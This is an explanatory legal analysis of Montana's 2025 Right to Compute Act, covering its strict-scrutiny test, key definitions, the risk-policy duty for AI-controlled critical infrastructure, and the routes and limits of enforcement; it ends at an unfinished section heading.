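# Montana's Right to Compute Act: what it protects, what it allows, and how it can be enforced

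## What does the Act say, and whom does it bind?

Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) lets state and local government restrict the private, lawful use of computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A narrowly tailored restriction goes no further than its purpose requires. A compelling government interest is a public purpose important enough to justify limiting a protected right, and the Act supplies its own definition. The legislature passed the Act as Senate Bill 212, which became Chapter 150 of the Laws of 2025. It is now sections 2-10-201 to 2-10-207 of the Montana Code Annotated, the official compilation of the state's statutes. Montana was the first state to enact such a law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), a bulletin from a firm that tracks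 state legislation.

The rule uses the language of strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that courts apply to a law. Courts normally reserve it for laws that burden fundamental rights, such as free speech or voting. The government must prove that the law meets the standard, which MultiState calls very difficult to satisfy. For example, the Montana legislature took absentee voting away from people who would turn 18 in the 30 days before an election. According to the Montana Supreme Court's opinion in *416 Mont. 44*, a district court found in 2022 that this severely interfered with those people's right to vote, so it applied strict scrutiny and held the law unconstitutional.

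Courts review most economic regulation far more leniently, under a standard called rational basis review. A court upholds the law if it can think of any legitimate goal that the law might rationally serve, whether or not the legislature had that goal in mind or gathered evidence for it. If a county capped the number of servers in any one building, its lawyer could defend the cap under rational basis review by pointing to a possible strain on the power grid, and would very probably win. If the Act applied, the county would have to show that the strain was real and serious, and that no milder rule would deal with it.

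The essay *The Right to Compute*, whose author supports the Act, predicts that courts in the other 49 states will mostly apply the lenient test to AI laws. That prediction is too broad for laws about what people may say or publish with a computer, because many of those already face strict scrutiny under the First Amendment. The Act adds the most protection where computing is more a business activity than a form of speech, such as running servers or mining bitcoin.

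Strict scrutiny usually comes from a constitution, which binds the legislature and can be changed only through a special amendment procedure. The Act is a statute, so a later legislature can amend or repeal it like any other law.

### From bill to law

Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, sponsored the bill. He had earlier sponsored a consumer privacy law and, in 2023, what MultiState describes as the country's first law protecting a right to mine bitcoin. He told Murphy (2025), a reporter covering the session, that the right to compute is "basically the right to use technology," and grouped computers with vehicles and the printing press. The Frontier Institute, a Montana policy group, backed him and helped draft the bill, according to *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* (Boeh, 2025). The institute's founder, Kendall Cotton, was still promoting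 the Act a year later, when he discussed why other states might copy it on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cotton, 2026).

Zolnikov introduced the bill on January 24, 2025. A Senate committee amended it on February 25 by 13 votes to 0, the full Senate passed it 50 to 0 on March 1, and the House agreed 61 to 38 on March 28, according to the legislative database entry LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025). A House committee that included eight Democrats had approved the bill 20 to 0, but on the floor a week later every Republican who voted supported it, while only three Democrats voted for it and 38 voted against (Olness and Dietrich, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025).

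Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on April 16, 2025, and it took effect immediately. Both LegiScan and Olness and Dietrich date the signing to April 16. Some accounts give April 17, probably because the bill received its chapter number that day and the news service MLex carried the governor's statement in *Montana Governor Gianforte signs 'Right to Compute' AI bill* (2025).

The bill's only amendment, made by the Senate committee, changed it considerably. The introduced bill would have required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to switch the AI off and return to human control. The committee replaced this with a duty to write a risk management policy. Zolnikov requested the change himself, according to the amendment draft of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). Several published descriptions do not reflect the amendment. Four months after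 the signing, Boeh still listed human override and annual reviews among the law's provisions.

### The preamble and the findings

In the preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the enrolled text sent to the governor, lawmakers praised the economic and national security benefits of computing and objected to the "far-reaching restrictions" on it that federal and state governments increasingly propose. But they also noted that technology industry leaders had themselves warned that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. A preamble creates no rights or duties, but a county or agency defending a restriction could fairly point out that the legislature took these warnings seriously enough to include them.

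The legislature's findings follow the preamble and are now in the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-202. Legislative findings* (2025). In them, the legislature derived a right to compute from two clauses of the Montana constitution. Article II, section 3 protects the right to acquire, possess and protect property, and Article II, section 7 protects freedom of expression. The legislature found that these rights "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. Its reasoning was presumably that a computer is property and people speak, write and publish with it, so a limit on computers limits both rights. Taylor Barkley writes in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that the Act therefore affirms an existing right and does not create a new one.

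Courts may or may not have to accept that derivation, and opponents can also draw on the constitution. The Montana Code Annotated's *Section 3. Inalienable rights* (2025) also guarantees a clean and healthful environment and attaches "corresponding responsibilities" to the enjoyment of these rights. A neighbor of a large data center could therefore invoke the same section as its owner.

The operative sentence in the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025) concerns government actions that restrict private ownership or use of computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The quoted clause can be read in two ways. It may describe all such restrictions, so that every one counts as an infringement and must pass strict scrutiny. Or it may set a condition, so that a challenger must first prove that a particular restriction infringes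 property or expression. The comma and the word "which" favor the first reading, as do the findings, where the legislature stated the rule without the clause. The preamble supports the second, because lawmakers wrote there that only "some" proposed restrictions may infringe these rights. Under the second reading, many ordinary regulations would never face strict scrutiny.

### Who must obey

The Act binds every "government entity", which the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) defines as any unit of state government, including counties, cities, towns, political subdivisions, and every branch and department of state or local government. The Act therefore binds the legislature, state agencies and, very probably, school districts and public universities.

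The Act expressly does not override federal law, which a state could not do anyway. Federal export controls on AI chips, for instance, still apply in Montana. The Act also leaves federal and state intellectual property law unchanged. The definition does not appear to cover tribal governments, because they are not units of state government.

The Act also does not cover private companies' own rules, because the companies are not government entities. An employer can ban chatbots at work, a landlord can forbid mining rigs in a lease, and a cloud provider can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms.

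The Act's definition of a government action covers measures "enacted by a government entity", and it is unclear whether that includes a law that voters adopt by initiative. It is equally unclear whether it includes a judge's ruling in a lawsuit between neighbors, since courts are a branch of state government but do not normally enact anything.

The Act puts one duty on private parties. A company or person that uses an AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, such as a power plant or water system, must develop a reasonable risk management policy. The duty applies only if the system makes "consequential" decisions or is a substantial factor in them. MultiState notes that the legislature did not define "consequential."

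### Which restrictions on computing count

"Computational resources" is the broadest term in the Act. It covers any tool, technology, system or infrastructure, digital or analog, that helps people compute or store, send, create or use data. Phones, servers, software, encryption and AI models clearly qualify. Data centers, meaning buildings or parts of buildings that house computers for storing or processing data, seem to qualify too, because the definition covers infrastructure and the legislature mentioned data centers elsewhere in the same section. It is harder to say where the definition stops. A substation that powers a data center "facilitates" computing, and so does the water that cools it. Read literally, the definition would even cover a filing cabinet, as an analog tool for storing information. A court would probably look for a limit in the Act's list of examples, which runs from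 hardware and sensors to cryptography and quantum applications and includes nothing like a cabinet or a water main.

The Act limits only "government actions", which it defines as laws, ordinances, regulations, rules, policies, conditions, tests, permits and administrative practices that restrict the "common or intended use" of computational resources by an "owner or invitees". A city ordinance against home servers would qualify, as would a state license required to train an AI model. Advice or a refusal to subsidize a data center would not, because neither restricts anyone's use.

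The effect of "common or intended" depends on whose intention counts. If it is the maker's, someone who uses gaming hardware for a novel purpose may have no protection until that purpose becomes common. If it is the owner's, nearly every use qualifies and the phrase excludes very little. The core rule also protects the ability to own computing as well as to use it, while the definition covers only use, by someone who is already an owner or an invitee. If a court read the definition strictly, the Act would not protect against a ban on buying a certain chip, though that reading would give the word "own" in the core rule almost no effect.

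The Act protects the right to "privately own or make use of" computing, so it does not cover a state agency's rules for its own staff and machines. Whether it covers the use of public library computers is less clear. If "privately" modifies only "own", a library patron who uses a county computer may have a claim. If it modifies both verbs, the answer depends on whether a private person using a public machine is making private use of it.

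"Invitee" comes from land law, where it means someone who enters at the owner's invitation, typically a customer in a shop. The term fits an employee or guest who uses a computer on the owner's premises well enough. It fits cloud customers badly, because they rent time on machines in buildings they never visit, and the Act doesn't define the term. It can be read to include them, since the provider has invited them to use its machines and leaving them out would exclude a large part of modern computing. But they are parties to a service contract, and the legislature could easily have written "users" or "customers". The problem may be smaller in practice, because a cloud provider intends to use its servers by renting them out. A law that restricts its customers therefore also restricts the provider, which can object in its own right.

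The legislature chose to word the Act this generally. An earlier Montana law, the Montana Code Annotated's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* (2025), instead names the kinds of local rule it forbids, including rules that keep digital asset mining businesses out of areas zoned for industry. The Act does not mention zoning, which leaves open whether a rule about where a building may stand restricts the use of the computers inside it.

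### The missing word "fee"

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) listed "fee" between "policy" and "condition" in its definition of government actions. The enrolled law has the same list without "fee", which narrows the definition. The Senate committee must have deleted the word, since it made the only amendment.

A government that wanted to charge for computing would argue that lawmakers considered covering fees and decided against it. Courts that consult a bill's history often give weight to such a change. Two other pieces of evidence support the same argument. When the legislature wanted to control charges, it did so expressly in the Montana Code Annotated's *69-3-332. Digital asset mining ratemaking* (2023), which bars the state's utility regulator from creating a class of electricity rates that unduly discriminates against digital asset mining. And *Lawmakers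 don’t want ratepayers saddled with data center costs* (Szpaller, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an interim committee chaired by Zolnikov himself unanimously advanced a draft bill to protect other power customers from paying for data centers. The committee evidently thought the state could still legislate on who pays.

The argument has a limit, because a city imposes a fee by ordinance, an agency by rule, or a planning board as a condition of a permit, and the definition still includes the words "ordinance", "rule", "condition" and "permit". A modest charge that covers the cost of inspections hardly restricts anyone's use of a computer. But a charge of a million dollars per server would work as a ban, and a court could treat the ordinance behind it as a government action without needing the word "fee". Ordinary charges are therefore probably safe and prohibitive ones probably are not,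 though the Act doesn't specify where one becomes the other.

### Can a legislature escape by making a use unlawful?

The Act protects computing only "for lawful purposes" and does not define "lawful". Read literally, the phrase would let the legislature avoid strict scrutiny by banning an activity outright. If the legislature made training a large AI model a crime, training one would no longer be lawful, so the Act would no longer protect it. A licensing rule would be less restrictive than a ban but would face strict scrutiny, because the training would still be legal. A county might also try to avoid strict scrutiny this way by passing an ordinance.

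The literal reading has some support. "Lawful" ordinarily means whatever the law permits at the time, and legislators may well have wanted to remain free to decide what is a crime.

Supporters of the Act read it differently. Barkley argues that government should "punish harmful conduct, not generalized capability". On this view, a "purpose" is what somebody uses a computer to achieve, and general law determines whether that purpose is lawful. Fraud, for example, is unlawful with or without a computer. Training a model is a way of using a computer, so a ban on it would have to pass the test. A close variant, with much the same result, is to ask whether the use would be lawful if the challenged restriction did not exist.

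The text favors the supporters. The Act recognizes acting against conduct that deceives or defrauds the public as a compelling interest. If the Act did not cover unlawful uses, the legislature would hardly have needed to list fraud, which was already unlawful. The constitution also gives the supporters some help. The Montana Supreme Court once ordered a new trial for a man convicted of killing an elk out of season, because the trial judge had not let him show that he did it to defend his property. The hunting law had not simply extinguished his constitutional right to defend it, and the legislature placed the right to compute in the same clause.

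Zolnikov's account also suggests that he expected later restrictions to face the test. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he said in the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. A bill then before the House would have regulated how health insurers use AI in decisions about care. If such a law barred insurers from using algorithms to deny claims, an insurer's challenge would fail immediately under the literal reading. Under the supporters' reading, deciding claims is a lawful purpose, so the state would have to justify the ban.

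## What must a government show before it restricts computing?

The Act requires a government to show a compelling interest, demonstrable necessity and narrow tailoring. If a city banned home servers because they might overload neighborhood power lines, a reliable power supply could well count as a compelling interest. The city would also need evidence that home servers strain the lines and that a ban would help. It would also have to explain why the ban covered a small server that draws less power than a refrigerator.

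### The burden of proof

The Act does not specify who must prove these things, or how convincingly. Courts applying strict scrutiny normally put the burden on the government, but the challenger must first show that the law infringes a fundamental right. *Montana Democratic Party v. Jacobsen* (2024), a Montana Supreme Court case about four election laws, describes this sequence. A court presumes that a statute is valid until the challenger makes that showing. The state must then show that the law is the least onerous way to achieve a compelling interest.

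One of the four laws banned paying people to collect and deliver voters' ballots. The challengers proved that the ban interfered with voting on Native American reservations, where many homes have no mail service. The justices agreed with the state that protecting the integrity of elections was a compelling interest. They still found the law unconstitutional because the state had no evidence of fraud in ballot collection in Montana, and the legislature could have banned only the dishonest conduct, which was already illegal. A government defending a restriction on computing could lose in the same way, even if its interest is compelling.

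Because the Act is a statute, a court would first have to decide whether the legislature adopted strict scrutiny's burden of proof along with its wording. The word "demonstrably" suggests that it did, since a challenger would have no reason to demonstrate that the rule it is attacking is necessary. But the legislature has assigned the burden more clearly elsewhere. The Montana Code Annotated's *49-1-210. Right to bear arms protected* (2025), which dates from 2023, forbids the state to burden gun rights "unless the state proves" that it has met a similar test. A government could argue that without such words the ordinary rule applies, and the person who sues must prove the case. That argument is probably weaker, because the Act repeats the strict scrutiny formula almost word for word, and courts usually assume that a legislature borrowing a formula also wants its established meaning. MultiState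 and Barkley, in his James Madison Institute article, both read the Act as putting the burden on the government.

How much proof a court would demand is less clear. In *Planned Parenthood of Montana v. State of Montana* (2025), the Montana Supreme Court quoted an older ruling that the state needs "clear and convincing evidence" of a genuine, medically acknowledged health risk before it interferes in private medical decisions. That standard is well above the one used in most civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not. The Act does not require that much proof, and a court could easily limit the rule to medicine.

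The Act has no separate test for minor restrictions. Read literally, it would apply the same test to a rule requiring server owners to register with the county as to a ban on servers. In the election case, by contrast, the Supreme Court did not use the strict scrutiny that the trial court had applied to the limit on absentee voting by people about to turn 18. It held that this law burdened voting only minimally, and it used a "middle-tier" test, which weighs the state's interest against the burden. The law failed that test too. A court reluctant to apply the Act's test to minor restrictions could rely on the disputed clause about infringing fundamental rights and hold that a trivial restriction does not infringe them.

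### What counts as compelling

The Montana Code Annotated defines a compelling interest as one that is "of the highest order in protecting the public" and "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". Courts ordinarily decide whether a rule's purpose is important enough before they consider alternatives to the rule. Under this definition, they must consider alternatives to decide whether the purpose is compelling. Preventing fraud, for example, is compelling only if no less restrictive measure would prevent it. Montana's religious freedom statute has a similar definition, in the Montana Code Annotated's *27-33-104. Definitions* (2025).

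The Act's definition of a compelling interest makes the test somewhat stricter. Courts sometimes accept a rule as narrowly tailored even when a slightly milder one is conceivable. Under the Act, the government has no compelling interest if a milder measure would achieve the same purpose. A government can still choose a ban over a warning label, which restricts less, if it can show that people ignore the label.

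The bill as introduced in the Montana Legislature limited compelling interests to those "in public health or safety", a phrase that appeared in the findings, the core rule and the definition. The enrolled law omits the phrase, so the Senate committee must have removed it. A government can now cite privacy, fair elections or consumer protection without presenting it as a matter of health or safety. The original limit fit poorly even with the bill's own examples, since fraud usually harms people's finances rather than their health.

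The interest must still be in protecting the public. A county that wanted to shield local shops from online competitors, or to save its staff some work, would struggle to meet that description. In the election case, the state pointed to the burden on election workers, but the justices noted that courts in the precedents the state cited had called this interest "important", a lower level than "compelling".

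### The four listed interests

The Act gives four examples of compelling interests and allows for others. The first is ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy. Without this example, an operator might have used the Act to challenge the Act's own requirement to develop such a policy. The example covers any AI system that controls a facility, while the requirement covers only "critical" ones. An agency with the power to make such rules could therefore extend the requirement to more systems and still cite a listed interest.

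The second compelling interest the Act lists is addressing conduct that "deceives or defrauds the public." Deception is broader than fraud, which normally involves cheating someone out of money or property. A fake emergency broadcast would qualify even if nobody lost money. The words "the public" might exclude a lie told to one person, though a government could argue that scammers who approach people one at a time are still deceiving the public.

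The third example is protecting individuals, especially minors, from people who distribute deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content with "actual knowledge" of its nature. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording, typically made with AI. The example clearly covers a student who posts a nude picture of a classmate knowing that it is fake. It doesn't cover the company whose software made the picture, or a website that should have noticed the fake but didn't. To regulate either, a government would have to rely on another interest.

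Finally, a government may act to prevent or abate common-law nuisances created by "physical datacenter infrastructure". A common-law nuisance is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with public rights, as court decisions define it. Constant loud noise from cooling fans is a likely example. The word "prevent" lets a government act before the nuisance begins, and "physical" seems to exclude complaints about what the computers inside do.

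Citing one of the four listed interests most likely establishes only that the government's purpose is important enough, and the government must still justify the particular rule. A government could argue that the legislature has already decided that nothing milder would do for these four purposes, because the examples follow the words "This includes", which refer back to the whole definition, including the part about alternatives. But the core rule separately requires the restriction to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored, so alternatives would still matter. If citing a listed interest were enough, a ban on all chatbots would stand because some people use chatbots to deceive, and the Act would protect very little.

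### From shutdown switches to risk policies

The introduced bill would have required a shutdown switch, which the Senate committee removed. It would also have required operators to review and test a risk management policy every year, including a backup plan for running the facility without AI.

The enrolled law requires much less. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the policy need only be reasonable, and the operator writes it "after deploying the system". The section sets no deadline, so an AI system could run a pumping station for months before anyone wrote the policy. It also does not require the operator to test the policy, update it or show it to anyone. In *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, Lee and Castro (2025) mistakenly list human takeover mechanisms among the law's requirements,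 as Boeh does.

A state agency might try to restore the shutdown-switch requirement by rule. Since the committee also removed shutdown from the listed interests, the agency would have to rely on a general interest in public safety. An operator would reply that the legislature had considered that requirement and replaced it with something milder.

Whoever writes the policy must consider a recognized framework for managing AI risk but doesn't have to follow one. The legislature named a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and "ISO/IEC 4200" from the International Organization for Standardization. It apparently meant ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organizations manage AI systems. The error probably doesn't matter, because any other recognized framework is also acceptable. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

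The list of facilities comes from a trespass law, the Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025). It includes power plants, substations, water treatment plants, pipelines, railroad tracks, dams and prisons, but does not mention hospitals, banks or data centers.

The duty applies only to "critical" AI, a term with many exclusions. It excludes systems intended for narrow procedural tasks, for preparatory work or for improving something a human has already completed. It also excludes cybersecurity tools, databases, spreadsheets, search engines and similar technologies, as well as programs that converse in natural language, if an acceptable use policy forbids them to generate unlawful content. Read literally, these exclusions exempt a cybersecurity system that can cut a substation off from its network. They also exempt a chatbot that advises a dam's staff, as long as its terms of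 use include the usual ban on generating unlawful content.

The duty's remaining scope depends on the phrase "consequential decision", which is undefined. In ordinary English, a decision to open a dam's gates is consequential. But Colorado's 2024 AI law, which had a very similar list of exclusions, used the phrase for decisions about individuals, on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the duty would hardly ever apply, because the systems that run power plants rarely make such decisions.

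### Intellectual property and federal law

The Act's exceptions for intellectual property and federal law are savings clauses, meaning that the Act leaves those laws unaffected. If a judge ordered a company to delete an AI model built with stolen trade secrets, the order would not have to pass the Act's test. The intellectual property clause names patents, copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets, but the list is open-ended. A singer whose voice had been cloned might argue that the clause also covers control over the commercial use of a voice.

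The clause on federal law protects only federal restrictions. If Congress merely allows states to impose a restriction, a restriction Montana imposes is still a state measure and must pass the test.

### Three invented rules

Suppose Montana required a license to train any AI model that uses more than a set amount of computation. The state would argue that the largest models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Preventing that is not a listed interest, but it is surely of the highest order. But a developer could train the same model in Wyoming and offer it to Montanans over the internet, so the state would have trouble showing that its license made anyone safer. The threshold would also be a crude measure, because it would cover a huge weather model and miss a smaller model trained to find security flaws.

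The developer would also point to milder alternatives, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a license. The Abundance Institute, which supports the Act, included SB 53 in a list of state policies not to follow in *AI* (2025), a presentation to a Montana legislative committee. A court could still use SB 53 as evidence that a less restrictive option than licensing exists, and the license requirement would probably fail.

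A ban on knowingly distributing deceptive deepfakes would do much better, because it would serve two of the interests the Act lists and would target conduct rather than software. The state would still need evidence of harm, and the result would depend on the drafting. A ban limited to fakes that injure someone and that a reasonable viewer would take for real is fairly narrow. It would already exempt clearly labeled fakes, so a challenger could not propose labeling as a less restrictive alternative. A ban that also covered obvious parody would be hard to defend. Even a ban that passed the Act's test would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

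Mandatory age checks for chatbots are the hardest of the three to predict. Protecting children is among the most compelling interests a government can have, but the deepfake example does not quite cover it, because a chatbot company does not usually know what its product generates for a particular child. The state would have to plead child safety as an interest the Act does not list. It could at least document individual cases of harm, which would be difficult for a catastrophe that has never happened.

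Tailoring would be the main problem. Requiring age checks for every chatbot would make adults prove their age even to ask a bank's website about opening hours. The state could instead require parental controls, or limit age checks to chatbots that offer romantic or sexual conversation. The limited age-check rule might well survive, but the general one probably would not. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but it used a test milder than strict scrutiny, so the Act could block a rule that the First Amendment allows.

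### Should AI laws face a higher standard?

The Act requires lawmakers to identify the problem and consider other solutions, as its supporters want. *The Right to Compute* criticizes rational basis review for discouraging lawmakers from doing this research, because a court might look more closely at a law whose reasons are on record. Frazier and Cotton discussed the same question in their podcast, where Cotton presented the Act as a way to protect access to AI.

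Others emphasize innovation. In the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, senior fellow Adam Thierer, who did not help write the bill, says he has argued for a "freedom to innovate" for 34 years. He hopes more states will pass such laws to counter "fear-based narratives". Lee and Castro warn that expansive AI rules would raise compliance costs and slow technological progress. Barkley says state law already prohibits almost all harmful uses of AI, and that small firms and universities need assurance that nobody will ban a new model merely because it is powerful. He thinks states should create safeguards "when harms are known".

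That last condition is the weak point in the case, because some harms may be too large to wait for. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the state would want to act before anyone tried. It would then have no past incidents to show a judge, and the lack of them counted heavily against the state in the ballot-collection case.

The Act leaves some room for prevention. A government must demonstrate that a restriction is necessary, but this need not mean that harm has already occurred. It could rely on laboratory tests of a model, near misses or accidents in other states. The nuisance example expressly covers prevention, and even the demanding standard for medical privacy requires proof of a risk, not of an injury. Lee and Castro object to rules made without evidence of harm and "foreseeable risks", which suggests that they would accept some rules made before harm occurs.

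This reply works for risks that experts can measure and broadly agree on, but less well for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, a risk about which experts disagree sharply. A judge who hears credible witnesses on both sides may well find that the state has not demonstrated that the restriction is necessary. Under rational basis review, the same disagreement would be enough for the state to win. Supporters can answer that the Act binds only governments in Montana and that Congress can still regulate such risks nationally, but Montanans would have to wait for Congress to do so.

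## Who can enforce the Act, and can later laws override it?

A court can apply this test only if someone brings a case, and the Act contains no express cause of action (a legal basis for suing). It sets no penalty for a government that breaks the rule and offers no damages or attorney's fees to a person who proves a violation. No agency is responsible for enforcing it. The Montana Legislature's index to the code lists seven sections of the Act, and none concerns remedies.

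Montana legislators have included enforcement provisions in other laws. The Montana Code Annotated's *2-3-114. Enforcement -- attorney fees* (2023), which covers the public's right to take part in government decisions, lets district courts set aside an agency's decision if a person whose rights were harmed files a petition within 30 days.

The omission also weakens the Act's one duty on private parties. If a power company never writes a risk management policy for its AI system, no agency is responsible for checking, and the company pays no fine. After an accident, though, an injured person might be able to cite the missing policy as evidence that the company was careless.

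### Routes to court

People who want to challenge a restriction on computing can sue under general Montana law. The most promising option is to seek a declaratory judgment, which states what the law is between the parties without awarding damages. Montana's Uniform Declaratory Judgments Act allows a person whose rights are affected by a statute or city ordinance to ask a court whether it is valid. A separate statute allows similar suits over state agencies' rules. If a city banned home servers, the owner of one could sue before the city fined anyone, and could ask for an injunction if the city ignored the ruling.

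The dispute must be real, so someone who merely disapproves of the ban could not sue. Under the Montana Code Annotated, the only way to get a declaratory judgment about a tax is through a separate procedure for taxes. A company that objected to a tax on servers would have to use that procedure.

A city might reply that the declaratory judgment law only provides a procedure, and that the owner still needs a right to enforce the Act. The Montana Supreme Court's decision in *Lyman Creek, LLC v. City of Bozeman* (2019) gives this reply some support. A company that shared a creek with Bozeman asked a court to declare that the city was violating the state's Water Use Act, partly by diverting too much water, and to order the city to stop. The justices upheld the dismissal because the legislature had left enforcement to the state's natural resources department, the attorney general and the county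 attorneys. But the company had not claimed that the city interfered with the company's own water right, and the justices noted that it could still sue to protect that right. The owner of a home server would be defending her own use of her own property, which is much closer to the suit the justices would have allowed.

The same opinion gives the test for an implied cause of action, a right to sue that courts infer when the legislature did not write one. The justices took the test from an earlier water case, *Faust v. Utility Solutions* (2007). Judges consider whether a right to sue would be consistent with the rest of the statute, what the plain language shows about the legislature's intent, whether an interpretation would produce absurd results, and how the agency in charge has interpreted the statute. They may also consider the legislative history.

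For the Right to Compute Act, consistency favors the challenger because the legislature chose no one to enforce the right to compute. A private suit would therefore not bypass any chosen enforcers, as one under the Water Use Act would have. A court also has no agency interpretation to consider, for the same reason.

The Act's plain language is more evenly balanced. It refers to "citizens' fundamental rights", and people can normally assert their rights in court. But it doesn't mention lawsuits, and in *Lyman Creek* the justices quoted a Montana statute that bars judges from acting "to insert what has been omitted". A challenger would also argue that a right nobody can enforce is absurd. That argument would be strong if a declaratory judgment were unavailable, but otherwise it is fairly weak.

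An implied cause of action, meaning a right to sue that courts infer from a statute, would matter most to someone seeking damages, such as a bitcoin miner who lost six months' income under an unlawful ban. The miner would probably fail, because Montana courts are cautious about inferring such rights. In *Ibsen v. Caring for Montanans* (2016), according to Justia's summary, they refused to let a business that had bought health insurance for its employees sue under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. The main federal civil rights statute would not help the miner either, because it covers only violations of federal law.

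The Act can also serve as a defense. If the city fined the server's owner, she could argue that the ordinance was invalid because it conflicted with state law. She would need no cause of action, since the city would have started the case. Barkley, writing for the James Madison Institute, calls the right to compute a "defensive mechanism" against government overreach. But the owner would have to break the ordinance first and pay the fine if she lost, a risk few companies would take to build a large data center.

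A defense also doesn't help someone whose permit application the county has refused, because the county doesn't need to take her to court. She would have to appeal the refusal through the usual procedures, which often have short deadlines, and argue that it violated the Act.

Cost will limit who uses any of these routes. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, and courts award legal fees in declaratory judgment cases only in limited circumstances. A hobbyist could easily spend more on a lawyer than her server is worth, so the Act's likely enforcers are companies with a lot at stake and advocacy groups that represent people for free.

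### Does the Private Property Assessment Act fill the gap?

The Montana Legislature directed in the enrolled bill that the Act become a new part of Title 2, chapter 10 of the code, and that the chapter's provisions "apply" to it. The chapter already contained the Private Property Assessment Act of 1995, which lets people sue the government and recover their legal fees. If the 1995 law covered restrictions on computing, it would supply much of what the Right to Compute Act lacks.

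The 1995 law concerns takings, which are government actions that deprive owners of property so severely that the constitution requires compensation. The Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-105. Impact assessment* (1999) requires each state agency to appoint a qualified person to review any proposed action that might be a taking. The reviewer estimates how likely a court is to find a taking, looks for alternatives that would reduce that risk, estimates the possible compensation, and identifies where the money would come from. The agency must give the governor a copy of the assessment before it acts, unless it faces an immediate threat to public health or safety. Counsel Stack's *§ 2-10-105 — Impact Assessment* (2026) lists no amendments to this duty since 1995.

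For years, owners could not enforce it. In its *Attorney General's Guidelines* (2011), revised in January 2011, the Montana Department of Justice told agencies that the law had not created "any right, claim, or cause of action". The legislature changed this later in 2011. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-112. Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025), an affected owner can now ask a court to declare an agency's action invalid if the agency skipped the assessment. The court must award attorney's fees to an owner who wins.

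This remedy will rarely help anyone challenge a computing rule, because the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-103. Definitions* (2025) defines its key terms narrowly. A "state agency" is a body in the executive branch of state government, which excludes cities, counties and the legislature. "Private property" means real property, such as land and water rights, so it excludes computers. The agency's action must also concern land management, water management or another environmental matter. A state license for training AI models would therefore not require an assessment, even if it put developers out of business.

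The instruction that applies the whole chapter to the Act is standard wording, which the Montana Legislature's *Bill Drafting Manual* (2024) requires in any bill with new sections, so legislators may never have thought about the 1995 law. A challenger could still argue that the legislature must have meant something by it, and the manual describes its purpose as making existing definitions, penalties and other provisions apply to new sections. But those provisions keep their own limits. The 1995 definitions begin "As used in this part", which confines them to the part of the chapter that contains the 1995 law.

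Even if a court accepted the argument, the challenger would gain little. The suit is about a missing assessment, so the agency could write one and adopt the same rule again. The court would not decide whether the rule was narrowly tailored.

The two laws could overlap if, for example, a state environmental agency refused a water permit for a data center, leaving the land with no profitable use. The landowner could sue if the agency had skipped the assessment, but she could have done that before 2025 too. She would also have to show that the refusal amounted to a taking, which is difficult. The department's guidelines describe a case in which stricter septic rules cut the value of riverfront land by two-thirds, and the owner was not entitled to compensation.

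### Which governments can the Act bind?

The Act is strongest against cities and counties. Local governments get their powers from the state constitution and statutes. A local ordinance that conflicts with a state statute is invalid, so a county cannot avoid the Act by declaring computing a local matter. The same rule applies to Montana cities with self-government charters, even though they may exercise any power that the constitution, state law or their charter does not deny them.

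State agencies are in a similar position. An agency has only the authority that statutes give it, and a court will strike down an agency rule that conflicts with a statute. If the legislature told an agency only to regulate AI "as necessary", the agency would have to use that power within the Act's limits. An agency would have a much better defense if a statute specifically ordered the restriction, because the conflict would then be between two statutes.

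The Act offers the least protection against new laws passed by the legislature. Its rule covers state statutes, but one legislature cannot bind the next. A later legislature could repeal the Act with a simple majority in each house and the governor's signature, or keep the Act and exempt a new law from it with a single sentence. Voters could do either through a ballot initiative.

The harder case is a later law that restricts computing without mentioning the Act. Suppose that in 2027 the legislature required a license to train large AI models. A developer would argue that the licensing requirement was a "law" and had to pass the Act's test. The state would answer that the newer and more specific statute prevails, and Montana's rules for interpreting statutes give a specific provision priority over a general one that conflicts with it. A court would first try to give effect to both. If the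 licensing law left the details to an agency, the Act could require the agency to draw them narrowly. If the legislature itself had set the threshold for needing a license, the requirement would probably stand. Legislators could make that result more likely by stating in the new law that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A judge would not have to accept that statement, but it would show that the legislators had considered the Act and wanted the license anyway.

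The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, a similar federal statute, applies to later federal laws unless they explicitly exclude it, and it expressly lets people raise a violation as a claim or defense in court. Montana's Right to Compute Act has neither provision. Even the federal clause on later laws has limited force, because a later Congress can override an earlier statute by implication as well as expressly, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012).

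The Act cannot limit Congress, which could even forbid states to regulate AI and so leave the Act with much less to do.

### Can the findings create a constitutional right?

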